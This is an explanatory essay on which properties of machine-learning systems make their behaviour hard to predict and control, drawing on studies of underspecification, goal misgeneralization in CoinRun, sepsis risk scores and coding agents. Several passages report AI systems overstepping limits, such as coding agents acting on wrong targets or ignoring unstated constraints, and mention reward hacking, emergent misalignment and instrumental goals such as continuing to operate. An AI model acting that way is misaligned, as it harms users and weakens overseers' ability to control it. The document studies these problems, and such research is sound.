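# Which properties of AI systems make their behaviour hard to predict and control

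## What it means to predict and control a machine-learning system

In machine learning, programmers do not write the rule that turns an input into an output. They write a procedure that finds such a rule, either from examples or by trial and error. Spam filters, medical risk scores, social-media feeds and chatbots are all made this way. Some of these systems do roughly what their makers expect for years. Others surprise their makers, or behave in ways that are hard to stop or correct. One influential account attributes the difference to four properties: how much the designers leave open, how directly the system acts on the world, how far it behaves as if it had a goal, and how far ahead it plans. Judging that account requires some clarity about what there is to predict and what counts as control.

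### From an objective to a system in use

The designers of a learned system start with an objective, a quantity they want to make large or small. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, is a risk score that many US hospitals use to spot sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its natural objective is prediction error on the records of past patients, since the hospital already knows which of them fell ill. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The first version used logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement (such as heart rate or a blood value) by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. During training, a program rather than a person sets the weights, repeatedly shifting them in whatever direction lowers the error until the error stops falling.

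Training produces a policy, the rule by which the system chooses an action in each situation. For a system that calculates risk scores, the action is only to show a number on a screen. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards, the action may be a move in a game or a change to a cooling plant's settings. Designers choose the objective, the data and the general form of the model, but they do not steer each step of the process that turns these into a policy. They can still read the policy of a model with a dozen parameters, but nobody can read a large language model's policy from its billions of parameters as one reads an ordinary program.

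During deployment, people use the trained system in conditions that may differ from those in its training data. A low error on the old records does not guarantee a low error on new patients. Designers therefore learn what their own system does largely as everyone else does, by testing and watching it.

### What one may want to predict

The hardest thing to predict is a single action, such as a word, a command or a move. Often nobody can predict it, though the final outcome is often easier. In his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines the chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to guess Kasparov's next move, yet he expects with some confidence that Kasparov will win. Likewise, when a friend drives him to the airport through a strange city, he can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns.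 He can make these predictions because he knows the goal and believes the player or driver is competent to reach it. One commenter objected that this is not mysterious and does not require intelligence, since anyone can predict the temperature of a room with a thermostat set to 20°C, even though nobody can predict when the heating will come on. The objection seems right, and it makes the point more general. With a learned system, though, observers have to infer the goal, and a wrong guess spoils the forecast.

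A hospital or a regulator will usually care more about the rate of failure over many cases, but an average rate doesn't show which cases will fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. The first system's success depends on how winding the road is and the second's on how thick the fog is, so a passenger with a map or a weather report can tell in advance whether to get in. The last two succeed and fail in no simple pattern, and possibly in no pattern at all, so the passenger can hardly tell in advance which journeys will go well. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) distinguishes predictability in this sense from reliability, since a system can fail predictably.

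People seem to be poor at such case-by-case forecasts for language models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites a test by Nicholas Carlini in which human guesses about whether GPT-4 would succeed were only marginally better than chance. GPT-4 is an old model, but the paper also cites a finding that human forecasts become less reliable as systems become more capable, so there is little reason to expect better forecasts for newer models.

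Prediction and control also have to account for the worst case. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic sampled 998,481 actions that its customers' systems took through software tools, and had its model Claude classify them. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But that is still about 8,000 actions, and the percentage does not measure how bad the worst of them could be. Ruling out every bad case in advance would require full verification, which *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes as no longer feasible for general-purpose systems. It makes the more modest proposal of predicting where a system will fail and keeping it out of those situations.

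### Three moments of control

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* counts a system as under control if people can stop it, overrule its decisions and correct its behaviour whenever they need to. Being able to do this at any time is a demanding requirement, because the available means differ before, during and after the system acts.

Before a system acts, people can specify its objective, training data, instructions and permissions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used AI agents, here meaning products that carry out tasks on a computer with limited supervision. It found a documented sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a mistake can affect, for only nine of them.

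People can approve, refuse or interrupt a system's actions while it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the setting. Anthropic found that newer users used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users (a turn is the work that follows one message from the user). They had moved from checking every step to intervening when something looked wrong. Staufer and colleagues describe two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, that give the user no way to be involved once a task is under way. Of the 30 products, 20 documented a way to pause or stop, and four had no documented stop option although they execute tasks autonomously. Staufer and colleagues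 did not test the products, so some may have stop options that are not documented.

Correcting a failure can mean undoing the damage or changing the system. In 2022 Epic replaced its first sepsis model, which had done poorly in several outside evaluations, with a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original three years later. Changing a model helps only where organisations install the new version, and it does not undo harm to patients whose sepsis the old version missed.

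An AI system's behaviour can be easy to predict but hard to control, or the reverse. Suppose someone has Comet place the same grocery order every week, and it has gone through fifty times. The outcome of the next order is highly predictable, but if the user notices three seconds in that the delivery address is out of date, they have no way to intervene, and the order goes to the old flat. A programmer who asks Claude Code to fix a fault may have no idea which file it will change or how, but under its default setting it makes the change only if the programmer approves.

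But prediction and control are not fully independent. A person's approval of a command is useful only if they can roughly foresee what the command will do. A programmer who approves two hundred commands without reading them has only nominal control. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* treats predictability as a precondition of effective control and, citing earlier studies, warns that a human in the loop may create a "false sense of security".

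### Agency as a matter of degree

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) use the concept of agency to explain why some systems are harder to predict and control than others. They chose the word to counter the view, which they find in earlier writing on computing and ethics, that developers fully control what their systems do. They also distinguish agency from bugs, because a system may surprise its developers even when every part works as built.

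Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree rather than drawing a line between agents and everything else. Philosophers tie agency to intentional behaviour, psychologists to planning, memory and self-control, and sociologists contrast it with the social structures that constrain people, so any single definition would start an argument over terminology. The textbook definition in computer science, an entity that perceives its environment and acts on it, is so broad that it covers nearly everything. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) observes that even a thermostat would qualify, and it also favours a spectrum over a yes-or-no test. Chan and colleagues therefore list four characteristics and hold that the more of them a system has, especially in combination, the more agency it has.

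Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal people give it without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if it were designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which it is designed or trained to make decisions that depend on one another over time to reach a goal, or to make predictions over a long horizon.

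Chan and colleagues use the example of writing a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, clicks on the results, reads the papers, follows up the bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic and would go through the literature on the internet itself. They mention WebGPT, an early language model with web access, as able to do this to some extent. They add that the user would not need to specify which papers are relevant, "or be able to". Handing these steps to the system makes the work more convenient but also takes away the user's control over them. A person using a search engine could notice at any step that the review was leaving out an important school of thought, whereas a person using the automatic system sees only the finished document.

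This openness is also part of the appeal of such systems. A system that is free to choose its means can search through more solutions, and some of them may be better than anything a person would have found. A designer who rules out confusing choices could exclude some of these better solutions. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a thirty-seventh move that looked confusing at the time.

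Chan and colleagues argue that calling a system agentic does not excuse the humans responsible for it, just as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They do not claim that the systems are conscious or feel anything. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) relied on the four properties in *The AI Agent Index* to decide which products of 2024 counted as agentic, and ended up with 67. Staufer and colleagues also drew on the list, among other sources, for their later index, but worded their criteria differently. This use suggests that the properties help to sort products, but whether they also explain failures is a harder question.

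Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, which they understand, following the roboticist George Bekey, as the ability to run for a long time without a human operator. Many factory robots are highly autonomous in this sense. A welding arm may work through the night unattended, but it repeats prescribed movements within the factory and affects only the product it is making. Chan and colleagues conclude that such robots "are autonomous but do not have agency", though "very little agency" would be more consistent with their view of agency as a scale. Autonomy in this sense corresponds most closely to directness of impact, and how long a system runs unattended is little indication of how much its designers left unspecified.

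Other authors use "agency" and "autonomy" differently. In the experiments of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), greater agency means greater autonomy, because the researchers hold the other components of agency fixed. Staufer and colleagues grade autonomy by the user's role, from an operator who directs everything to an observer who watches. Claims about "autonomous AI" from different papers may therefore concern different things.

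### A risk score, a recommender and a coding agent

Three kinds of system serve as examples from here on. The gradings below are rough judgements. Chan and colleagues call for ways of measuring agency but do not provide a scale.

| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical risk score | Low to moderate | Low | Low | Almost none |
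| News recommender | Moderate | High, in small steps | Moderate to high | From none to considerable |
| Coding agent | High | Moderate to high, depending on settings | High | Moderate to high |

The clinical risk score is the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Every 15 minutes it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and a score above a chosen threshold alerts the staff. The model has little agency because it can affect patients only through what the staff decide to do, but it is still hard to predict in some respects. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own past patients. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 in one system and 37 in another. Across the four systems, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged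 at such a threshold had sepsis, so there were roughly three to seven false alarms for every true one. A hospital that used another system's threshold could miss many cases or raise many more false alarms. But it could detect the problem from its own records and change the threshold, which is why the case counts as fairly well controlled.

A news recommender chooses which articles each reader sees and in what order. Its designers give it a number to raise, such as clicks, and leave the choice of articles to the learned policy. No editor approves each page, so the recommender affects readers directly, although any single recommendation matters little. How far ahead it plans depends on its training. A myopic recommender, optimised only for the next click, does not plan. Others use reinforcement learning to raise engagement over a longer period, and Chan and colleagues report that Meta, YouTube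 and Spotify had already deployed reinforcement-learning recommenders in live products. Two recommenders may look identical to the reader and differ only in whether they plan, so comparing them is a good way to study what planning adds.

A coding agent such as Claude Code takes a request in ordinary language, reads files, edits code and runs commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) but only about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). Users thus left most of the method unspecified, and the agent settled it. Each user message led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes to over 100. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and the figures rest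 on Claude's reading of the transcripts. They also leave out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity, and where people are presumably less involved than these averages suggest.

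## Underspecification: what training and instructions leave open

The gradings in the table above follow Chan and colleagues, who use "underspecification" to mean giving a system a goal without a method. They cite *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) for the term, but in that paper a training process is underspecified if it could have produced many different models that all do equally well on the usual test.

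Underspecification in training and in instructions can occur separately. A risk score only shows a number, but its training data may leave open which of a great many formulas produces that number. When a programmer asks a coding agent to make a web page load faster, the agent's underlying model is already fixed, and the programmer deliberately leaves the choice of method to the agent. The designers of the risk score, by contrast, may not know that their data allowed more than one formula.

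Misspecification differs from underspecification in that the objective itself is wrong. Suppose a hospital wants to detect sepsis but trains its model to predict which patients doctors will treat for sepsis. A perfect model would reproduce the doctors' oversights, and so would any other model that did well on this objective. Reward hacking, where a system scores highly in a way nobody intended, is also a problem of misspecification. With underspecification, the objective may be right, and some of the models that score equally well on it may do what the designers want, but nothing in training selects them.

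### Many models with the same score

The formal definition starts from risk, a model's average error on cases like those in its training data. If P is the distribution that the training cases come from, f a model that maps an input X to a prediction, Y the right answer and ℓ a measure of how wrong a prediction is, then the risk is

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

F* is the set of models, among those the designers' chosen form allows, whose risk is close to the lowest achievable. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could return many members of F*. This causes trouble only if those models behave differently in use, as they can on cases that do not come from the training distribution P.

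Suppose a model has to predict a number y from two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and both equal y in every training case. The model's prediction is a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which in training always comes to (w₁ + w₂)y. Any pair of weights that sums to 1 therefore fits perfectly, and the training data give no reason to prefer one such pair over another. But the predictions can differ in a new case. If x₁ is 10 and x₂ is 0, a model with weights 1 and 0 predicts 10, one with weights 0 and 1 predicts 0, and one with weights 3 and −2 predicts 30.

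The starting weights determine which solution training reaches. The error depends only on the sum of the weights, so each step of ordinary training changes both by the same amount and the gap between them stays constant. Weights that start at 0.3 and −0.1 end at 0.7 and 0.3, and the model predicts 7 for the new case. Weights that start at −0.2 and 0.4 end at 0.2 and 0.8, and it predicts 2. Programs usually draw the starting weights at random, using a number called the random seed, so here the seed determines how the model treats a whole class of future cases.

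The standard check cannot reveal this. Designers set aside a random part of their data before training and test the finished model on it. Because x₁ and x₂ are also equal in the set-aside cases, all these models get a perfect score, however many cases are tested. A held-out test is good at catching a model that has merely memorised its training cases, but it measures performance on P, and the models in F* are by definition those that perform almost equally well on P.

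Underspecification can occur even when a model starts from a correct theory of its subject, as D'Amour and colleagues show with a standard model of epidemics. The model has two unknowns, the rate at which an infected person infects others and how long that person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only the growth rate. If each infected person infects 0.7 others a day for two days, cases at first grow just as fast as if each infected 0.3 others a day for ten days. But in the model, the first epidemic peaks with about 5% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 30%.

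### Training the same model again

To find out whether real systems have this problem, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model several times, changing only an arbitrary detail, usually the random seed. They confirmed that the copies did about equally well on the held-out test, then gave them stress tests of behaviour that matters in use but that the ordinary test does not cover. They looked for differences between the copies' stress-test results, because if all copies fail in the same way, the likelier cause is a mismatch between the training data and the real task. For instance, one skin-cancer model relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in its data, so any model that did best on those data would have used them.

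The spread was clearest in ordinary image recognition. Fifty copies of a standard classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy on normal test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the normal images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

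The medical results are more mixed. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies varied more in accuracy on the new camera than on the ordinary test, and the smaller number of images (287 against 3,712) did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies predicted probabilities that matched actual rates of disease nearly equally well on each of the four familiar cameras, but they differed clearly on the new one. A clinic with the new camera would have received better or worse probabilities depending on the random seed used in training.

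The evidence from a model for skin conditions is weaker. Ten copies of the model differed in how well they did on patients of different skin types, but chance could explain the variation for three of the four types tested. Chance was a less likely explanation for the fourth type (p = 0.03), which made up about a fifth of the test cases. One such result out of four is limited evidence, and D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

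Their study of health records is closest to the sepsis score. The model predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Hospitals routinely run most of the relevant blood tests in the morning, and tend to run them at other hours when someone is worried about a patient. A model can therefore learn to treat the hour of a test as a warning sign, although the hour depends more on staff habits than on the patient's kidneys. The researchers trained 15 models (three kinds of network with five seeds each), then shifted the recorded times and deleted blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis.

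The models were scored on a combination of how many cases they caught and how many of their alarms were right. On the original records, the gap between the best and worst model was 1.14 to 1.22 points, depending on the time of day. After both changes, it widened modestly to 1.64 to 1.96 points, and part of the gap reflects the different kinds of network. Among the five models of one kind, between midnight and 6 a.m., the gap grew from 0.21 to 0.53 points while the average score fell by about 1.5. Most of the loss was therefore common to all five, and underspecification does not explain that part. Individual decisions varied more than these averages suggest. For two models that differed only in their seed, the changes reversed many of each model's decisions about who was at risk, but mostly at different moments or for different patients.

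Language models show the same pattern. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, five times from scratch and adapted each copy 20 times to the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same. The 100 resulting models had similar test scores, between 0.87 and 0.90, but the correlation between their judgements about occupations and the actual share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

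All these differences are between separately trained copies of a model, not between repeated runs of one copy. A hospital can test the copy it has bought and learn how it behaves, but it cannot assume that the findings will hold for the next version, even if the developer retrains it on the same data. Underspecification is also hard to diagnose from outside. The second Epic sepsis model needed very different alarm thresholds in four health systems, but differences between their patients alone could explain this, and only someone able to retrain the model could tell how much the random seed contributed.

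### When training leaves the goal open

Training can also leave open what a system pursues. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gives the standard demonstration, using CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

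As in the two-feature example, "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward in every training level. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this case from misspecification because the reward was correct. An agent with a misspecified reward scores highly while doing something unwanted, whereas this agent scored badly on the reward it was trained on. They call the failure goal misgeneralization, meaning that the system keeps its abilities after a distribution shift but acts as if it had a different goal. They consider this potentially more dangerous than a loss of ability, because an agent that can't act competently can do only limited damage.

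It is hard to tell which goal such an agent has learned. To test whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But the system also contained a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the policy. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so the policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

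In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things, and the training levels were consistent with either goal.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels made the agent far better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. The amount of variety needed evidently differs from task to task, and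 Langosco and colleagues leave open which substitutes for the intended goal agents are most likely to learn.

Later work tries to rely less on a designer's foresight. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best achievable one, helps. An agent that runs past the coin has high regret on the levels that separate the coin from its substitute. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept learning in the changed levels, without any reward information there, also came to pursue the coin.

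Researchers have since produced similar effects in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Answering correctly and answering "A" earned the same reward, and the models learned to go by position. Their behaviour also changed on kinds of question not in the training data.

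Emergent misalignment is a looser parallel, in which further training on a narrow set of examples, such as harmful advice, makes a language model behave badly across many subjects. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists it beside goal misgeneralisation as a case of unintended generalisation. A plausible explanation is that the examples fit both "give bad advice on this subject" and "be harmful", and training does not settle which one the model learns. But the examples were themselves bad, so this is not a clean case of a model learning the wrong goal from a correct objective. In both lines of work, the researchers also built the training data to bring out the effect, so the results show that language models can misgeneralise in this way but give little evidence of how often ordinary training makes them do so.

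### What agents do with an incomplete instruction

An instruction can leave open what the user wants as well as how to do it. If a programmer tells an agent to delete the old branch (a separate line of work on the same code) and there are five, the instruction doesn't specify which one the programmer means. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' possible responses into asking a question, going ahead on a stated assumption, and going ahead with no sign of having noticed the gap. The third is the worst for control, because the user has no reason to suspect that there was a choice.

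In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 69 tasks in running and maintaining software, such as removing stale branches or rolling back a release. They worded each task in 32 ways, varying how clearly the instruction described the action, how exactly it identified the target and how much damage a mistake could do. The correct action for each task stayed the same, and the agents could act without anyone's approval. Across five combinations of a language model and a harness (the program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results), the agents acted on a wrong target or did more than necessary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's headline range of 55.8% to 67.8% is higher because it counts only runs in which the agent acted.

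Vague descriptions of the target did the most harm. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that were correct and stayed within bounds fell from 67.9% when the instruction named the target exactly to 8.6% with the vaguest wording. Part of this drop is built into the test, because an agent can't tell which branch is right when several fit the description. The agents should then have asked or stopped, but they still acted in 36.4% to 81.3% of these runs.

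The agents acted about as often when the possible damage was high (64.0% of runs) as when it was low (65.5%). Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives an agent something definite to ask about, whereas danger alone does not. Overall, the rate of asking ranged from 1.7% to 44.5% and depended on both the model and the harness. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs under OpenAI's own harness and in 10.5% under another. These figures are not estimates of accident rates, because the models were not the strongest of 2026 and a real workplace would offer more context for working out what the user meant.

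*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that includes newer models. It tested 20 combinations of model and harness on 48 tasks, for 20,160 runs in all. Each task came in a version with full instructions and in versions where the goal, the context or the constraints were vague or missing. The table gives averages, in per cent, for the versions with something missing. Its last column is the researchers' estimate of what would have happened if the agents' questions had received full answers. In the actual runs nobody replied, so an agent that rightly stopped to ask counted as having failed.

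| What the instruction lacked | Task completed | Completed within the constraints | Same, with questions answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal | 13.8 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context | 21.0 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints | 77.5 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Huang and colleagues scored the agents against rules that nobody had told them, so the zero in the last row shows that the agents could not be relied on to infer unstated limits, not that they disobeyed. The estimate beside it suggests that asking questions would seldom have helped. This fits Ji and colleagues' explanation. An agent can hardly overlook a missing goal, but when a prohibition is missing, the instruction still looks complete and the work goes just as smoothly.

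Performance with full instructions was also a poor guide to performance with incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, two OpenAI models, were the top two of the five models when the instructions were complete, but came fourth and fifth when averaged over the six incomplete versions. Accounting for the estimated effect of answered questions did not change that order. Like a hospital that picks a model by its held-out test score, a buyer who picks an agent by its score on well-specified tasks may not get the one that performs best in use.

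Some of the guessing probably results from how developers train language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) points out that this training mostly rewards answering questions and gives little practice in deciding when to ask one. Telling a model to ask is apparently not enough. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models prompted to ask either asked about everything or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They had more success with training that rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. In *CLEAT* (2026), an agent trained to clarify asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and judged correctly whether to ask in about 84% of cases overall. It is not yet clear whether such training would help with missing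 prohibitions, where the agent has much less information to work from.

### What to pin down

Machine learning is useful because it lets people leave the method open. If ophthalmologists could write down exactly how to recognise a diseased retina, nobody would need to train a model to do it. Similarly, a user who has to name every file and command may as well do the work alone. This seems a good reason not to regard underspecification of the method, which is what Chan and colleagues mean by the term, as a defect.

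It is a much weaker argument against closing the gaps that D'Amour and colleagues describe. The members of F* do equally well on the ordinary test, so choosing among them on other grounds need not reduce accuracy on that test. In a preliminary experiment, a kidney model trained without the time of day matched the original on the ordinary test. In CoinRun, the 2% of levels that were altered gave the agent no information about how to jump over an obstacle. In both cases the designers added information about what should count as success, or what should not matter to it, and left the rest to learning.

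Stress tests can guide that choice. When D'Amour and colleagues averaged the predictions of all 50 image classifiers, the average did worse on pixelated images than the best single copy, so selecting one copy can work better than pooling them. But a copy that passes one stress test may fail another. Among the BERT models, most correlations between results on different tests of language understanding were weak. Each concern therefore needs its own test, and someone has to think of the concern first. For example, engineers who do not know when a hospital draws blood will not think to test a model with those times shifted.

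D'Amour and colleagues expect some aspect of almost any complex model to be underspecified. If they are right, underspecification alone cannot explain why some systems behave as expected and others do not. That seems to depend more on how many unfamiliar situations a system will meet and what it can do in them. An eye clinic can list its cameras and test the model on each, but nobody can make a comparable list for a coding agent that works in other people's repositories.

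Fuller instructions help in some of these situations and take little effort to write. Ji and colleagues advise users to name the exact target, and Huang and colleagues advise them to begin by stating which operations and data are permitted. Neither measure protects a user who forgets to state a prohibition or never imagined needing one. For the most destructive commands, Ji and colleagues therefore also propose a block in the operating system that would stop the command or require outside confirmation, however the agent had interpreted its instructions.

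## Goal-directedness: when it helps to treat a system as pursuing something

A programmer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug usually can't predict which files it will change, but she may still be fairly confident that it will fix the bug. She is relying on the agent's goal-directedness, which Chan and colleagues define as acting as if built to achieve a particular objective. This definition concerns behaviour, so a system can meet it without having desires or any explicit record of a goal.

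### The intentional stance

This way of attributing goals goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) contrasts two of his strategies for explaining what a thing does. We can take the physical stance and predict its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Or we can take the intentional stance, "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires, and work out what such an agent would do.

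The choice between a mechanical description and one in terms of goals depends on which predicts better for the effort. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, which saying that it wants to reach the ground does not. A description in terms of goals works better for the Go program AlphaGo. Its policy network, which proposes moves, plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and informative. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises Dennett's view as being that talk of goals is justified by this usefulness for prediction.

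Goal-directedness depends partly on the observer. An engineer with a lift's wiring diagram can predict where the lift will stop without attributing a goal to it. A passenger without the diagram may do better to assume that the lift is trying to get to the floor whose button she pressed.

### Why outcomes are easier to predict than means

Yudkowsky could predict that Kasparov would win, but not which moves he would make. There seem to be two reasons for this, and they matter for control in different ways.

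Many routes may lead to the same goal, so knowing a system's goal may not be enough to predict its route. Suppose a robot on an open grid has to reach a square ten steps to the right and ten steps up, and always takes a shortest path. An observer who knows this can predict that the robot will reach that square in 20 steps. But there are 184,756 shortest paths, and if the robot is equally likely to take any of them, the observer has almost no chance of predicting which one it will take. This is often harmless, but it becomes a problem when the routes differ in something the observer cares about but the goal leaves out, such as whether the robot crosses a flower bed.

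The other reason is that the observer may be unable to work out which routes are good. A chess position may have only one winning move, which a perfect player is certain to make, but a weaker player still can't predict it. If Yudkowsky could reliably predict Kasparov's moves, he could play as well as Kasparov. Similarly, everyone knew that AlphaGo was playing to win, but they couldn't quickly tell whether its confusing thirty-seventh move was brilliant or a mistake.

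Goal-directedness also makes forecasts of the outcome more robust. If the police close a motorway, a competent driver will still get to the airport by another road, so the forecast of the arrival remains correct even if the forecast of the route does not. The same flexibility makes partial restrictions less effective, because a system blocked from using one undesirable method may switch to another that nobody had thought of. Knowing the final goal also does not reveal every instrumental goal, such as acquiring money or continuing to operate, that might help the system reach it.

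All this assumes that the observer has identified the system's goal correctly. In the CoinRun experiments, anyone who thought the agent was pursuing the coin would have predicted the wrong end point in level after level. The agent's competence made this mistake harder to notice, because it avoided every obstacle on its way to somewhere else. A clumsy agent would have ended up in many different places, and the observer would soon have doubted the forecast. An observer who doesn't know the goal can predict neither the outcome nor how the system will reach it, and must rely mostly on past behaviour in similar situations.

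### Three formal accounts

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's two stances into rival statistical explanations of the same behaviour. A device explanation is a rule that gives the system's reaction to each immediate situation, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent explanation names a goal and assumes that the system takes one of the best actions for reaching it, apart from occasional errors. M_d is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the device explanations, and M_g is the same average over the agent explanations. If both kinds of explanation are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

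P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tried this on a simulated grid with four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. A device could react only to what was in front of it and to its own last move, which still allows about 280 trillion rules. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each behaviour's probability under each kind of explanation. A lower figure means the explanation made the behaviour more probable, and a difference of 1 means a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

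| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heading for one balloon, then switching to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| The same, if the observer assumes one fixed goal | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

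Going straight to a balloon favours the agent explanation by nearly 1,000 to 1. The roundabout trip favours it even more strongly, because that balloon was hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would have been unlikely to get there. The method classifies the random walk as a device with probability 0.92, although both explanations predict it poorly. The method picks the better of the two explanations, even when neither is good.

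When the system switches balloons, an observer will conclude that it is an agent if they allow for a change of goal, and otherwise that it is a device. Even the observer who allowed for a change became certain of the new target only after the system had passed the entrance to the middle corridor. Anyone who needed to intervene before then would have had to guess the target.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this approach considers only what a system does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the flow of water, so the method might count it as an agent. They propose instead that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. The rock doesn't meet this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

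Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.3. To find out whether the mouse is an agent, an experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. If it now goes left, it had earlier chosen the right because the cheese was usually there. Another test would be to make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually lands on the wrong side.

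The definition gives some unexpected results. A thermostat isn't an agent, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent, since the designers would have built the thermostat differently had they known about the rewiring. They say the same about most reinforcement-learning systems, where the training process adapts to a changed environment but the finished policy generally doesn't. On this view, the trained CoinRun agent isn't an agent. The distinction has some practical use, because a system that still adapts may find new methods after the world changes, while a frozen policy will keep behaving as it did before.

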